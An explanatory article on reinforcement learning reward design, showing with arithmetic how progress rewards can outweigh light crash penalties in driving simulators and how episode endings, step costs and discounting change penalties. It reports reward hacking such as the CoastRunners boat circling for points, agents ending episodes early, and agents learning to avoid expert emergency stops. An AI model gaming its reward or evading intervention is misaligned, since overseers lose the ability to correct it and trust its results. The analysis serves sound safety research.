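# Reward functions that pay for progress and penalise catastrophe too lightly

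## Rewards, returns and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function written by its designers scores the result, and over many attempts the program shifts towards behaviour that earns a higher total score. For robots and driving systems, designers often give many small rewards for progress and a single penalty for disaster. If the penalty is too small, the behaviour with the highest total can be unacceptably dangerous.

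Ordinary reward settings can penalise a crash too lightly relative to the reward for progress. MetaDrive is a free simulator in which researchers train driving programs, and *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) calls it the most popular benchmark in recent work on safe reinforcement learning for driving. Its documentation page, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, lists the default settings. A simulated car earns one point for each metre it advances along its route, a small bonus for speed, and ten points for arriving. It loses five points if it hits another vehicle or an obstacle, and the trip ends.

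On a 300-metre route, ignoring the speed bonus, a car that drives the whole way safely earns 310 points. (Speed summed over equal time steps is proportional to distance, so the bonus only slightly raises the points per metre.) A car that never leaves its parking space earns 0, and a car that crashes halfway earns about 145, which is 150 for the distance minus 5 for the crash. Any passenger would choose the parked car over the one that crashes, but the crash scores higher. It also scores higher than a cautious car that covers only 100 metres before the time limit. The safe full trip still scores highest, so this ranking does no harm to a car that can drive perfectly, but it matters for any car that can't, including every car at the start of its training.

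### Agent, policy and return

The agent is the program that acts. At each time step it is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state, partly by chance. The car's state is its position, its speed and what surrounds it, and its actions include steering and braking. The reward function is the rule that then gives the agent a number, the reward, which can depend on the state the agent left, the action it took and the state it reached. An episode is one complete attempt, here one trip. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* applies the same terms to a board game, where the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

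A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For every state, it gives the probability of each action the agent might take. Training changes the policy but normally leaves the reward function as the designers wrote it.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Since chance plays a part, the same policy produces different returns on different days, so what counts is the average, the expected return. For a policy π it is

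$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step it lies in the future; with γ = 1 the rewards are simply added. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over the episodes that π could produce, each weighted by its probability. An optimal policy is any policy with the highest expected return.

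Because expected return is an average over outcomes, a reward function can put every outcome in the right order and still rank a dangerous policy above a safe one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, which is the order most people would choose. A policy that arrives safely on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Knox uses the same figures and marks the result as a mismatch with what people want.

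### A ranking that exists before any training

The formula does not refer to how the agent learns; as Knox puts it, "Learning is not a consideration". Once the reward function, the discount factor and the simulator's dynamics are fixed, every possible policy has an expected return, including policies that no one will ever train. The reward function therefore ranks all policies before any training. This is why a few lines of arithmetic were enough to show the problem with the parked car, and no simulation was needed.

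A designer cannot express every ranking in this way. Precup, Littman, Singh and others (2021) studied which tasks a reward function can express if it depends only on the current step. They found that it can express many, but proved that it cannot express some instances of each of the three kinds of task they defined: a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering of behaviours, and an ordering of whole episodes.

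A trained car may keep crashing because the reward function ranks a crash-prone policy first and training found that policy, or because the reward function ranks a safe policy first and training failed to find it. The first is a fault in the reward function, and the second is a fault in learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this distinction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early survey of accident risks. They wrote that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A right objective can also lead to harm if the training data are too thin or badly chosen, or if the model is too simple for the task. A crash penalty that is too small is a fault in the reward function, so better training won't fix it.

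*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turns the distinction into a test. Each of its small grid worlds has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that represents what the designers actually want. The paper calls any failure a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. After some tuning, two standard learning algorithms collected the visible reward quite well. Unsurprisingly, they still did badly on the hidden function in the specification worlds, since they observed nothing that contained the missing information.

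Researchers still distinguish failures of learning from faults in the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to agents built on language models, and one of its worlds shows how small the difference between the two may be. The agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. The reward it observes equals the safety score, so an agent that ends up in the water has failed at learning. If the observed penalty for the water were made small enough and nothing else changed, an agent that ended up in the water might be following the optimal policy.

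An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when its reward function is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) retells the usual example, a video game in which the agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to run to the end of the level, which nearly always led it to the coin during training but not afterwards. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected similar cases from several kinds of deep learning system. The opposite case, in which the agent does well by a flawed reward function, is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, object that both names unfairly blame the agent, which has only done well at the problem its designers set.

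In practice, poor behaviour can come from both a flawed reward function and a failure to learn. *MetaDrive* (2021) tests agents in a version of its simulator where there are obstacles on the road and a collision does not end the trip. Each collision adds one unit of cost, which the researchers passed to the agent as a negative reward. They trained two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, for 500,000 steps each. On test roads, the SAC agent averaged 327 points and reached its destination on 80% of trips, while the PPO agent averaged 197 points and reached it on 21%. The reward function ranks policies the same way for both agents, so the gap between them comes from learning.

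The SAC agent also had an average collision cost of 3.38 per trip, and weak learning is a less convincing explanation for that. The researchers trained another SAC agent with a limit on its collision cost, and it averaged 1.90 and scored 324 points. The two agents' scores differed by three points, which is less than the variation between training runs. The safer agent arrived less often, on 71% of trips, and the optimal policy is unknown, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, if the collision cost can nearly double while the score stays about the same, a learner trained on that score has very little reason to avoid collisions.

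More training or a stronger algorithm helps when an agent has not yet found a safe optimal policy, but makes things worse when the optimal policy is itself dangerous, because it brings the agent closer to that policy. In the second case, a weak algorithm may have hidden the problem. Telling the cases apart requires at least the returns of the trained policies, which published work often omits. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight driving papers whose reward functions included hints about how to drive, and only three reported return. Readers of the other five can't easily tell whether the collisions came from poor optimisation or from the reward function.

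### Catastrophes, penalties and symbols

A catastrophe here is an outcome that the people affected would not accept in exchange for any ordinary amount of progress. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate group of such people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision, however far it travelled before the impact. By contrast, people do burn more fuel to arrive sooner, so a reward function should trade fuel against travel time.

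The definition allows people to accept some risk. They drive knowing that crashes happen, and sometimes stay at home in severe weather. A reward function can represent that attitude with a very large but finite penalty. Some crashes also fall outside the definition. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined came from a racing video game, and they exempted it from real-world safety standards. The grid worlds of Leike and colleagues include milder harms too. In one of them, pushing a box irreversibly into a corner takes 10 points off the hidden score, while reaching the goal adds 50. An agent that does this and reaches the goal promptly still outscores one that stands still for the whole episode, so under that scoring the harm is worth accepting to reach the goal.

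The progress reward, r, is the positive reward for each step that brings the agent nearer the goal or keeps it moving fast. A full trip takes N steps, so without discounting it earns Nr in progress rewards. The failure penalty, K, is a positive number that the reward function deducts once, when the catastrophe happens, making the reward at that moment −K.

Many designers add a step cost, a small negative reward at every step to discourage delay. Leike and colleagues subtract 1 point per step and give 50 at the goal, where the episode ends. A terminal state is one that ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no more reward. In MetaDrive's default settings, the destination and a crash are both terminal states.

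The fourth symbol is the discount factor γ. The agents in *MetaDrive* were trained with γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. There is some confusion about whether γ is part of the task at all. According to Knox and colleagues, the usual view is that a task with a natural end, such as a drive, should not itself include discounting, but researchers discount anyway because it helps their algorithms learn.

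Real reward functions usually have more terms than r and K. The reward in CARLA, another driving simulator, is a weighted sum, which multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, gave positive weights to speed and to distance covered towards the goal, and negative weights to collision damage, overlap with the pavement and overlap with the opposite lane. Only the relative sizes of such weights matter, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Whether a penalty of 5, or of 5 million, is light or heavy therefore depends on r and N. In MetaDrive, a penalty of K = 5 equals the reward for driving five metres along the road.

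Two reward functions can also have the same optimal policy but differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns it. In an experiment in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), about 5,000 of some 10 million randomly generated reward functions made the intended policy optimal, and a simple learning algorithm approached that policy at very different speeds depending on which of them it used. Designers therefore sometimes speed up learning by adding extra reward, for instance for keeping to the middle of the lane. This is called reward shaping, and it is distinct from the reward that defines the task, which measures outcomes people care about, such as arriving or crashing. Some forms of shaping provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, but an arbitrary addition can make a different policy optimal.

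## How small progress rewards outweigh one large penalty

Knox demonstrates the fault with a five-step drive. A car gets +1 for progress on each of the first four steps, then crashes on the fifth and gets −1, so its return is 4 − 1 = 3. Another car stays parked and gets 0 at every step, so its return is 0. The car that crashes scores higher, even though it is sensible to reward progress, penalise a crash and give nothing for standing still.

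The problem comes from adding the rewards up. If a drive's score were its lowest single reward, the drive that crashes would score −1, less than the parked car. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025), which looks at other ways of combining rewards, warns that in safety-critical settings a sum may obscure rare low rewards, because occasional high rewards can mask dangerous behaviour. In Knox's example, even four ordinary rewards are enough to outweigh the crash penalty.

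This crash scores below parking only if the penalty exceeds 4. If the car drove for 100 steps before crashing, the penalty would have to exceed 100. The penalty is fixed, but the progress reward it has to outweigh grows as the car keeps moving.

### The break-even crash rate

In the general case, a full trip of N steps earns Nr. Suppose that any crash happens halfway, which is also what Knox and colleagues assume in their survey of driving papers. A trip with a crash then earns Nr/2 − K, and a parked car earns 0. A policy that crashes on a fraction q of its trips has the expected return

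$$J(q) = (1-q)Nr + q\left(\frac{Nr}{2} - K\right) = Nr - q\left(\frac{Nr}{2} + K\right)$$

Each crash costs the penalty K plus the half-trip of progress that the car never makes. Driving and parking are equally good when J(q) = 0, which gives the break-even crash rate:

$$q = \frac{Nr}{Nr/2 + K}$$

If a full trip earns 100 points and a crash deducts 200, the break-even crash rate is 100/250, or 40%. A car that crashes on 39% of its trips therefore scores higher than one that stays parked. Solving for the penalty gives K = Nr(1/q − 1/2), so lowering the break-even rate to one crash in 10,000 trips requires K = 999,950. The table shows what other penalties imply when a full trip is one kilometre long and earns 100 points.

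| Penalty K | Break-even crash rate per trip | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 0.5 km |
| 200 | 40% | 2 km |
| 950 | 10% | 9.5 km |
| 9,950 | 1% | 99.5 km |
| 999,950 | 0.01% | 9,999.5 km |

If K is less than Nr/2, the formula gives a rate above 100%. Then even a car that crashes halfway through every trip earns more reward than a parked one, as happened on the 300-metre MetaDrive route.

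The formula is a special case of an idea from utility theory. Given a bad, a middling and a good outcome, there is some probability at which a rational agent would be indifferent between the middling outcome and a gamble on the other two. Knox and colleagues write p for the probability of the good outcome and solve

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where each G is the return of one kind of trip and p = 1 − q. This version also works when parking doesn't earn 0, for instance because of a step cost. In their illustration a crash returns −10, parking −5 and a successful trip 10. That gives p = 0.25, so driving beats parking as long as the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes.

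### Distance per crash

The last column of the table follows from the break-even rate. If a full trip is L kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers L(1 − q/2) kilometres per trip on average. Dividing by q gives the distance per crash, and at the break-even rate this is

$$L\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{K}{Nr/L} = \frac{K}{\text{reward per kilometre}}$$

The length of the trip doesn't affect the result, because a car breaks even with a parked one if it earns exactly the crash penalty, K, in progress rewards between one crash and the next. For the same reason, it doesn't matter where on the trip the crashes happen. An arrival bonus or a step cost would complicate the result, but the ratio still gives a quick first estimate.

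At 1 point per metre and K = 100, a car that crashes every 100 metres scores as well as a parked car. With MetaDrive's default penalty of 5 points, that distance falls to five metres, leaving aside its bonuses for speed and arrival. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) kept MetaDrive's distance reward but deducted only 1 point for a crash in the runs that used reinforcement learning alone, so one metre of progress offsets one crash. The general design is still in use. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) also adds up distance and speed and deducts a fixed amount for a collision. This structure is sound if the penalty is large enough.

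The break-even distance per crash is also a safer figure to quote than the break-even crash rate per trip. With 100 points per kilometre and K = 200, the distance is two kilometres on both a one-kilometre trip and a ten-kilometre trip. The rate is 40% on the shorter trip and above 100% on the longer one, which wrongly makes the reward function look more lenient on the longer trip.

### Fast or slow

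A safe full trip still scores highest, so a high break-even rate doesn't mean training will produce a car that crashes that often. The choice is usually between two ways of driving, one faster and a little more dangerous than the other.

Suppose the fast policy earns ΔR more than the slow one on a trip without a crash, and its probability of crashing is higher by Δq. A crash costs the penalty K, plus the reward F that the car would have earned on the rest of the trip. If F is about the same for both policies, the fast one has the higher expected return when

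$$\Delta R > \Delta q\,(K + F)$$

Suppose driving fast earns 10 extra points but adds one percentage point of crash risk, and a crash forfeits 50 points on top of the penalty K. The fast policy scores higher on average if 10 > 0.01 × (K + 50), so K must exceed 950 before the slow policy scores higher. With the penalty of 200 from the earlier example, the fast policy would score higher even if it added almost four percentage points of risk.

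The smaller the added risk, the larger the penalty has to be. If speeding adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, K must exceed 9,950. A designer may accept the fast policy in such a case, but should do so deliberately.

The extra reward for speed has to come from somewhere. On a fixed route, a reward per metre adds up to the same total at any speed. Many reward functions, however, pay only for speed above some minimum. The documentation of highway-env, a widely used set of driving simulations, gives the typical form in highway-env's *Rewards*:

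$$R = a\,\frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}} - b \cdot \text{collision}$$

Here v is the car's speed, and a and b are fixed weights. The project leaves out any reward for keeping a safe distance, on the grounds that an agent should learn to do so anyway because the car in front could brake at any moment. That is a good reason to keep the reward function simple, but the agent's caution then depends on b being large enough relative to a.

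Knox and colleagues examined a highway-driving reward function by Min, Kim and Huh (2019) in which progress rewards can outweigh the collision penalty. At each step it gives (v − 40)/40 points, where v is the car's speed, between 40 and 80 km/h. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the trip. Knox and colleagues assume a one-kilometre trip and 30 steps per second. At 80 km/h the trip takes 1,350 steps at 1 point each, for a total of 1,350. At 60 km/h it takes 1,800 steps at half a point each, for a total of 900. A crash halfway through the trip at 80 km/h leaves 675 − 10 = 665 points.

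On these figures, and ignoring the small terms for overtaking and changing lanes, the faster car earns more reward on average than a slower car that never crashes, unless the faster car crashes on more than about 66% of its trips. The number of steps per second is a guess, because the first author no longer knew it, but it hardly affects the result. At ten steps per second, the threshold is 64%.

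A policy that is both fast and safe would beat both of these, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that a trained car would drive this way. But there is some evidence that trained drivers respond to the size of the penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), simulated drivers learned by driving among one another. Each earned 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and lost C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is speed in metres per second and the researchers drew C at random between 0 and 1. In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 lost as many points as it earned from eight waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.1 lost fewer than it earned from one. Some of the drivers avoided collisions above all else, and others largely ignored them and concentrated on staying in the centre of their lane. The size of the penalty wasn't the only difference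 between them. If C was at least 0.5, a collision also ended the drive, so the driver lost all later rewards.

### Large beside a step, small beside a trip

The penalty of 10 in the highway example is ten times the most a car can earn for speed in one step, so it may well have looked heavy to the designers. But a step lasts a thirtieth of a second, so a car at full speed earns the penalty back in a third of a second. Over a kilometre, the penalty is less than 1% of the progress reward.

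The length of a time step is often chosen for technical reasons unrelated to the reward. If the car receives a reward at each step based on its current speed, halving the step length doubles the number of rewards and so doubles the total for a trip. The crash penalty stays the same, so it is half as large relative to the trip's reward, even though the reward function hasn't changed. Rewarding distance covered avoids this problem, because the car covers less distance in a shorter step.

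Mixing penalties that apply once with penalties that apply at every step can produce odd results. The reward function for CIRL, a driving system by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), deducted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, and also 100 points at each step for overlapping with the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues calculate that, at ten steps per second, one second in the wrong lane loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Because both penalties are listed as 100 points, the difference appears only when one adds them up over a trip. The same function adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward at every step, so at 60 km/h the car makes up the 100 points lost in a collision in a sixth of a second, or less than three metres.

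Step penalties can also add up to more than the penalty for a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle, which might do better to crash into it than to wait, because a long wait can be penalised more than the collision. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) deducted 0.1 points per step, at ten steps per second, and 10 points for a collision, so standing still for ten seconds lost as many points as colliding. A crash also ends the trip and stops the step penalties, so a car with no prospect of getting past the obstacle could improve its return by crashing.

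Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning design a reward function for a small grid world. The agent's task was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

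At some point, 83% of participants chose rewards by ranking the four conditions from worst to best and giving each a number to match. Only about 30% mentioned how the rewards would accumulate. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the ranking looks reasonable. The agent receives 0.3 at every step for being hungry but not thirsty, while walking to the food risks making it thirsty.

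53% of the participants submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. The study used a single toy problem with a one-hour limit, and most of the participants were students, so the percentages may not carry over to professional teams. But designers who set a crash penalty too low make the same mistake. A designer who checks only whether a crash is worse than a metre of progress will correctly conclude that it is when K = 5, but policies that crash will still earn more total reward than safer ones.

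### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known case of small rewards adding up to bad behaviour comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

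The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, and it never had to finish the course. On average it scored 20% more than human players and, according to OpenAI, more than is possible by completing the course normally.

Like the crashing car, the boat collected many small rewards while behaving in ways nobody would want, and crashing reduced its total reward too little to change that. OpenAI doesn't mention any deduction for crashes. But a larger crash penalty probably wouldn't have fixed the problem, because at best the boat would have learned to circle the lagoon without hitting anything, and it still wouldn't have finished the race.

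The underlying fault is that the targets come back, so the boat can keep collecting rewards until the game ends. A car rewarded for distance on a fixed route can earn at most Nr, so a designer can work out how large the penalty K must be in comparison. In the lagoon, only the time limit caps the boat's total reward. The remedy there is to reward something else, such as progress along the course.

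DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, and notes that shaping can do this unless it is potential-based. Potential-based shaping pays only for changes in a quantity that depends on the agent's state, such as its distance from the finish. Without discounting, the shaping reward for a lap that ends where it began then adds up to zero, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Knox and colleagues also treat circling for reward as a different fault from a wrongly ranked crash, and check for it separately. They found no blatant cases in the driving papers, perhaps because designers tuning their reward functions by trial and error would notice a car going in circles. Too small a penalty is harder to spot, since a car that sometimes crashes looks much like one that needs more training.

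*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* points out that some common measures of progress in driving, such as speed or distance travelled, also reward a car for driving away from its destination. Unless something else in the reward function or the episode's rules prevents it, the car could circle a block indefinitely and accumulate enough reward to outweigh any fixed crash penalty.

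## How episode endings and discounting change the size of a penalty

The penalty written into a reward function is rarely the full effect of a crash on a car's total reward. If the crash ends the trip, the car also loses every reward it would have earned afterwards. If every step subtracts a point, ending the trip early saves points instead. Discounting shrinks rewards and penalties that are far in the future. Two reward functions with the same penalty K can therefore discourage crashing to very different degrees.

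### Losing the rest of the trip

Suppose a car earns r per step on a trip of N steps, and a crash after t steps ends the trip. Compared with driving on safely, the crash costs

$$K + (N - t)\,r$$

The second term, the lost progress already counted in the break-even formula, applies even if the designer sets K to zero. With N = 100, r = 1 and K = 0, a car that crashes halfway gets 50 points and a car that keeps driving gets 100, so the reward function favours avoiding the crash even without a crash penalty. But a parked car gets 0, so a car that crashes, however early, scores at least as well as one that never sets off. Ending the episode at a crash gives the agent a reason to drive carefully, but only an explicit penalty can give it a reason to stay parked.

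The effective penalty for a crash can differ greatly from the written one, because ending the episode also removes any future reward. In *Integrating Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-based Path Planners for Automated Driving* (2020), a collision deducts 1 point and ends the episode, while arriving earns 100 points. A car about to arrive therefore loses 101 points by crashing, whereas a car with no prospect of arriving loses 1 point, plus or minus whatever it would have collected along the way. The lost future reward grows with the car's skill, so it is smallest early in training, when crashes are most common.

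Some researchers use the hidden penalty deliberately. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy example movements, ended an episode when a body part such as the head or torso touched the ground, and the character earned no reward for the remaining time. The paper describes this as another way to shape the reward. Ending episodes early also kept the early training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground.

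When a failure ends an episode, the future reward the agent loses doesn't depend on how bad the failure was. In the driving study *InDRiVE* (2025), hitting a pedestrian and crossing a lane marking both end the episode. At the same point on the route, the agent loses the same future reward either way, so only a separate written penalty could make the collision worse for the agent than the lane crossing.

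If the episode continues after a crash, a car can still earn the reward for reaching its goal. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a car 1 point for reaching its goal, deducts 0.75 for each collision and lets the car continue. A car that collides once and then arrives gets 0.25, which is less than it would get for a trip without collisions but more than a car that never moves gets. A second collision would bring the total down to −0.5. If the first collision ended the episode, the car would get −0.75 instead of 0.25.

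### Step costs and early exits

When every step carries a penalty, ending an episode early avoids further penalties instead of forfeiting further rewards. Knox recommends a reward of −1 per step when the aim is to reach a goal quickly, because the return is then minus the time taken. But a disaster that ends the episode also stops the penalties.

Imagine a grid world with a goal 20 steps away and lava 2 steps away. Each step costs 1 point, either destination ends the episode, and reaching the goal earns nothing extra. Walking to the goal returns −20 and walking into the lava returns −2 − K. The lava is the better choice until K exceeds 18. With a step cost of c, distances of n_goal and n_lava, and a bonus B for arriving, the goal is better when

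$$K > c\,(n_{\text{goal}} - n_{\text{lava}}) - B$$

A large enough bonus can thus replace the penalty, but only for an agent that can find the goal. An agent that would otherwise wander until a 100-step time limit gets a return of −100, so however large the bonus is, the agent does better by entering the lava unless the penalty K exceeds 98.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) analyse an even smaller case, a chain of four states in which the unsafe state is one move from the start and the goal is two. The agent loses 1 point per move. If it loses no more than that for entering the unsafe state, the optimal policy goes straight there. The penalty has to exceed 2 before the goal becomes the better choice. This threshold is higher if the last move towards the goal often fails, because the agent loses a point on every attempt and a quick failure becomes relatively more attractive.

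They also trained agents in a lava world. Agents lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 point for reaching the goal, and a random move replaced the agent's chosen move a quarter of the time. They varied the lava penalty from 0 to 5. With small penalties, the agents learned unsafe policies that ended episodes early. Although this is a toy problem, the result is direct evidence that trained agents behave as the arithmetic predicts.

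A penalty for running out of time can create the same incentive in driving. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) deducts 10 points for a timeout and 1 + v points for a collision, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. Both end the trip. A stuck car that is about to time out loses 10 points by waiting and 4 by driving into something at 3 metres per second. Any collision below 9 metres per second, about 32 km/h, is penalised less than the timeout. The reward for distance covered barely changes the comparison, since the car has covered nearly the same distance either way. A car that can get moving again usually has a better option than either, so this fault would show up only in awkward situations.

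### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number to every reward can change which policies are optimal, unlike multiplying every reward by the same positive number. If the designer adds c to the reward at each step, the undiscounted return of an episode of T steps changes by cT, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

In the lava world, adding 2 to each reward changes the reward per step from −1 to +1. Walking to the goal now returns 20 and the lava returns 2 − K, so the lava is the worse choice even with no lava penalty. But wandering until the 100-step time limit returns 100, which is more than either. According to Knox, for a shift to be harmless, all possible ways of continuing from each state must have the same length. Tasks that never end or always run for a fixed number of steps meet this condition, but tasks with a goal or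 a failure state usually don't.

This happens because an agent earns zero after the episode ends, and the constant is not added to that zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing more and takes no more actions, and show that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with reward 0. If all rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] is enough to reverse the behaviour. No real program matches this idealisation, but the same mechanism operates in the lava world.

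A designer can add a constant to every reward without noticing. *SMARLA* (2023) describes a highway task that deducts 10 points for a collision and gives up to 0.5 points per step for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane. The reward is then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If −10 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 1, the rescaling adds 10 to every reward and divides the result by 10.5. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, so a crash on step 10 forfeits 20 further steps worth at least 10 original points each, or at least 200 points on top of the written penalty of 10. A crash on the last step still loses only about 10. The incentive to drive fast also becomes tiny compared with the incentive to keep going, because a step with no bonus scores 0.95 and the best possible step scores 1.

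### Bonuses for staying alive

Standard simulated walking tasks deliberately include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for every step the robot stays upright. A fall ends the episode, so the robot loses the bonus for every step that was left. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed the bonus from three of these tasks so that the task reward would not implicitly contain the safety objective they wanted to study. Researchers who leave the bonus in may credit a safety method with caution that the bonus produced.

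Rewards for surviving can also make an agent too cautious. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) trained a legged robot to follow speed commands. The reward was an exponential function of the error in the robot's speed, so the robot received some reward even when standing still. On the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones, it tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and it never crossed under this reward alone. The researchers added a bonus for moving forward at close to the commanded speed.

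Imitation learning provides some of the best evidence on both kinds of bias. In one common method, a classifier estimates how much each step resembles an expert's demonstrations, and a formula turns that estimate, D, into a reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that the popular formula −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it works as a survival bonus. In their three-state example, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With their reward values and γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77, while a route that goes back to the first state once before finishing returns about 1.06, even though the backward step earns almost nothing.

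The alternative log D is never positive and has the opposite bias. A third formula can be positive or negative, but early in training it gives mostly negative rewards, because the classifier can easily distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained with it often end episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

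*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive, negative and neutral rewards. In every environment, agents given positive rewards failed to learn the task, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In GoToDoor, an environment with several terminal conditions, agents given negative rewards had shorter episodes than those given neutral rewards but succeeded less often. They would have looked more efficient if judged by average episode length alone.

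*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a simple check for this bias. The agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end episodes does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1. To correct this bias, Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after the ending instead of assuming that the reward is zero.

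### Time limits

When a time limit stops an episode before it reaches a true terminal state, researchers call this truncation rather than termination. Knox advises that training should value the future at zero after termination, but after any other stop should include the estimated value of the final state, meaning the return the agent could still have expected from there. Without that correction, the algorithm treats running out of time much like a crash with K = 0.

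*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows how strong the effect can be. The researchers fine-tuned agents, including one that lands a simulated spacecraft, while an expert could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they set the penalty for being stopped to zero, so the agent should have kept its original behaviour. When they treated each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed. They fixed this by treating the stop as a truncation, which changes the training target for a stop with penalty e from −e to −e + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. That makes sense for an intervention that only interrupts the task, but not for a real catastrophe, after which there is no future value to add.

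Time limits can also hide a catastrophe by ending the episode before it happens. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a legged robot for being at a target during the last part of each episode. If that final period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. A real robot, which has no episode resets, would crash. Raising the penalty for falling can't fix this, because the episode ends before the fall. The researchers had to make the final period long enough that the robot had to come to a stable stop.

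### Discounting a distant crash

A discount factor of γ multiplies a penalty n steps ahead by γⁿ. Knox recommends working out how long it takes for a reward to lose 90% of its weight. With steps of 0.1 seconds, common in driving, this takes 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 22.9 seconds at γ = 0.99 and almost four minutes at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, an event a minute ahead probably has a negligible effect on what the agent learns.

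Consider a car that will earn r at each of the next 100 steps and then crash. At γ = 0.99 the crash keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6% of its weight. The rewards before it lose much less, because most of them come sooner:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{99} 0.99^{t}\, r = \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99}\, r \approx 63.4\,r$$

Staying parked is better only if 0.366K > 63.4r, so K must exceed about 173r. Without discounting, 100r would be the threshold. For a crash n steps ahead, the general condition is

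$$K > \frac{\gamma^{-n} - 1}{1 - \gamma}\, r$$

and it grows exponentially with n.

| Steps before the crash | Time at 0.1 s per step | Weight of the crash at γ = 0.99 | K needed without discounting | K needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 s | 36.6% | 100r | 173r |
| 229 | 22.9 s | 10% | 229r | about 900r |
| 458 | 45.8 s | 1% | 458r | about 9,900r |
| 600 | 60 s | 0.24% | 600r | about 41,500r |

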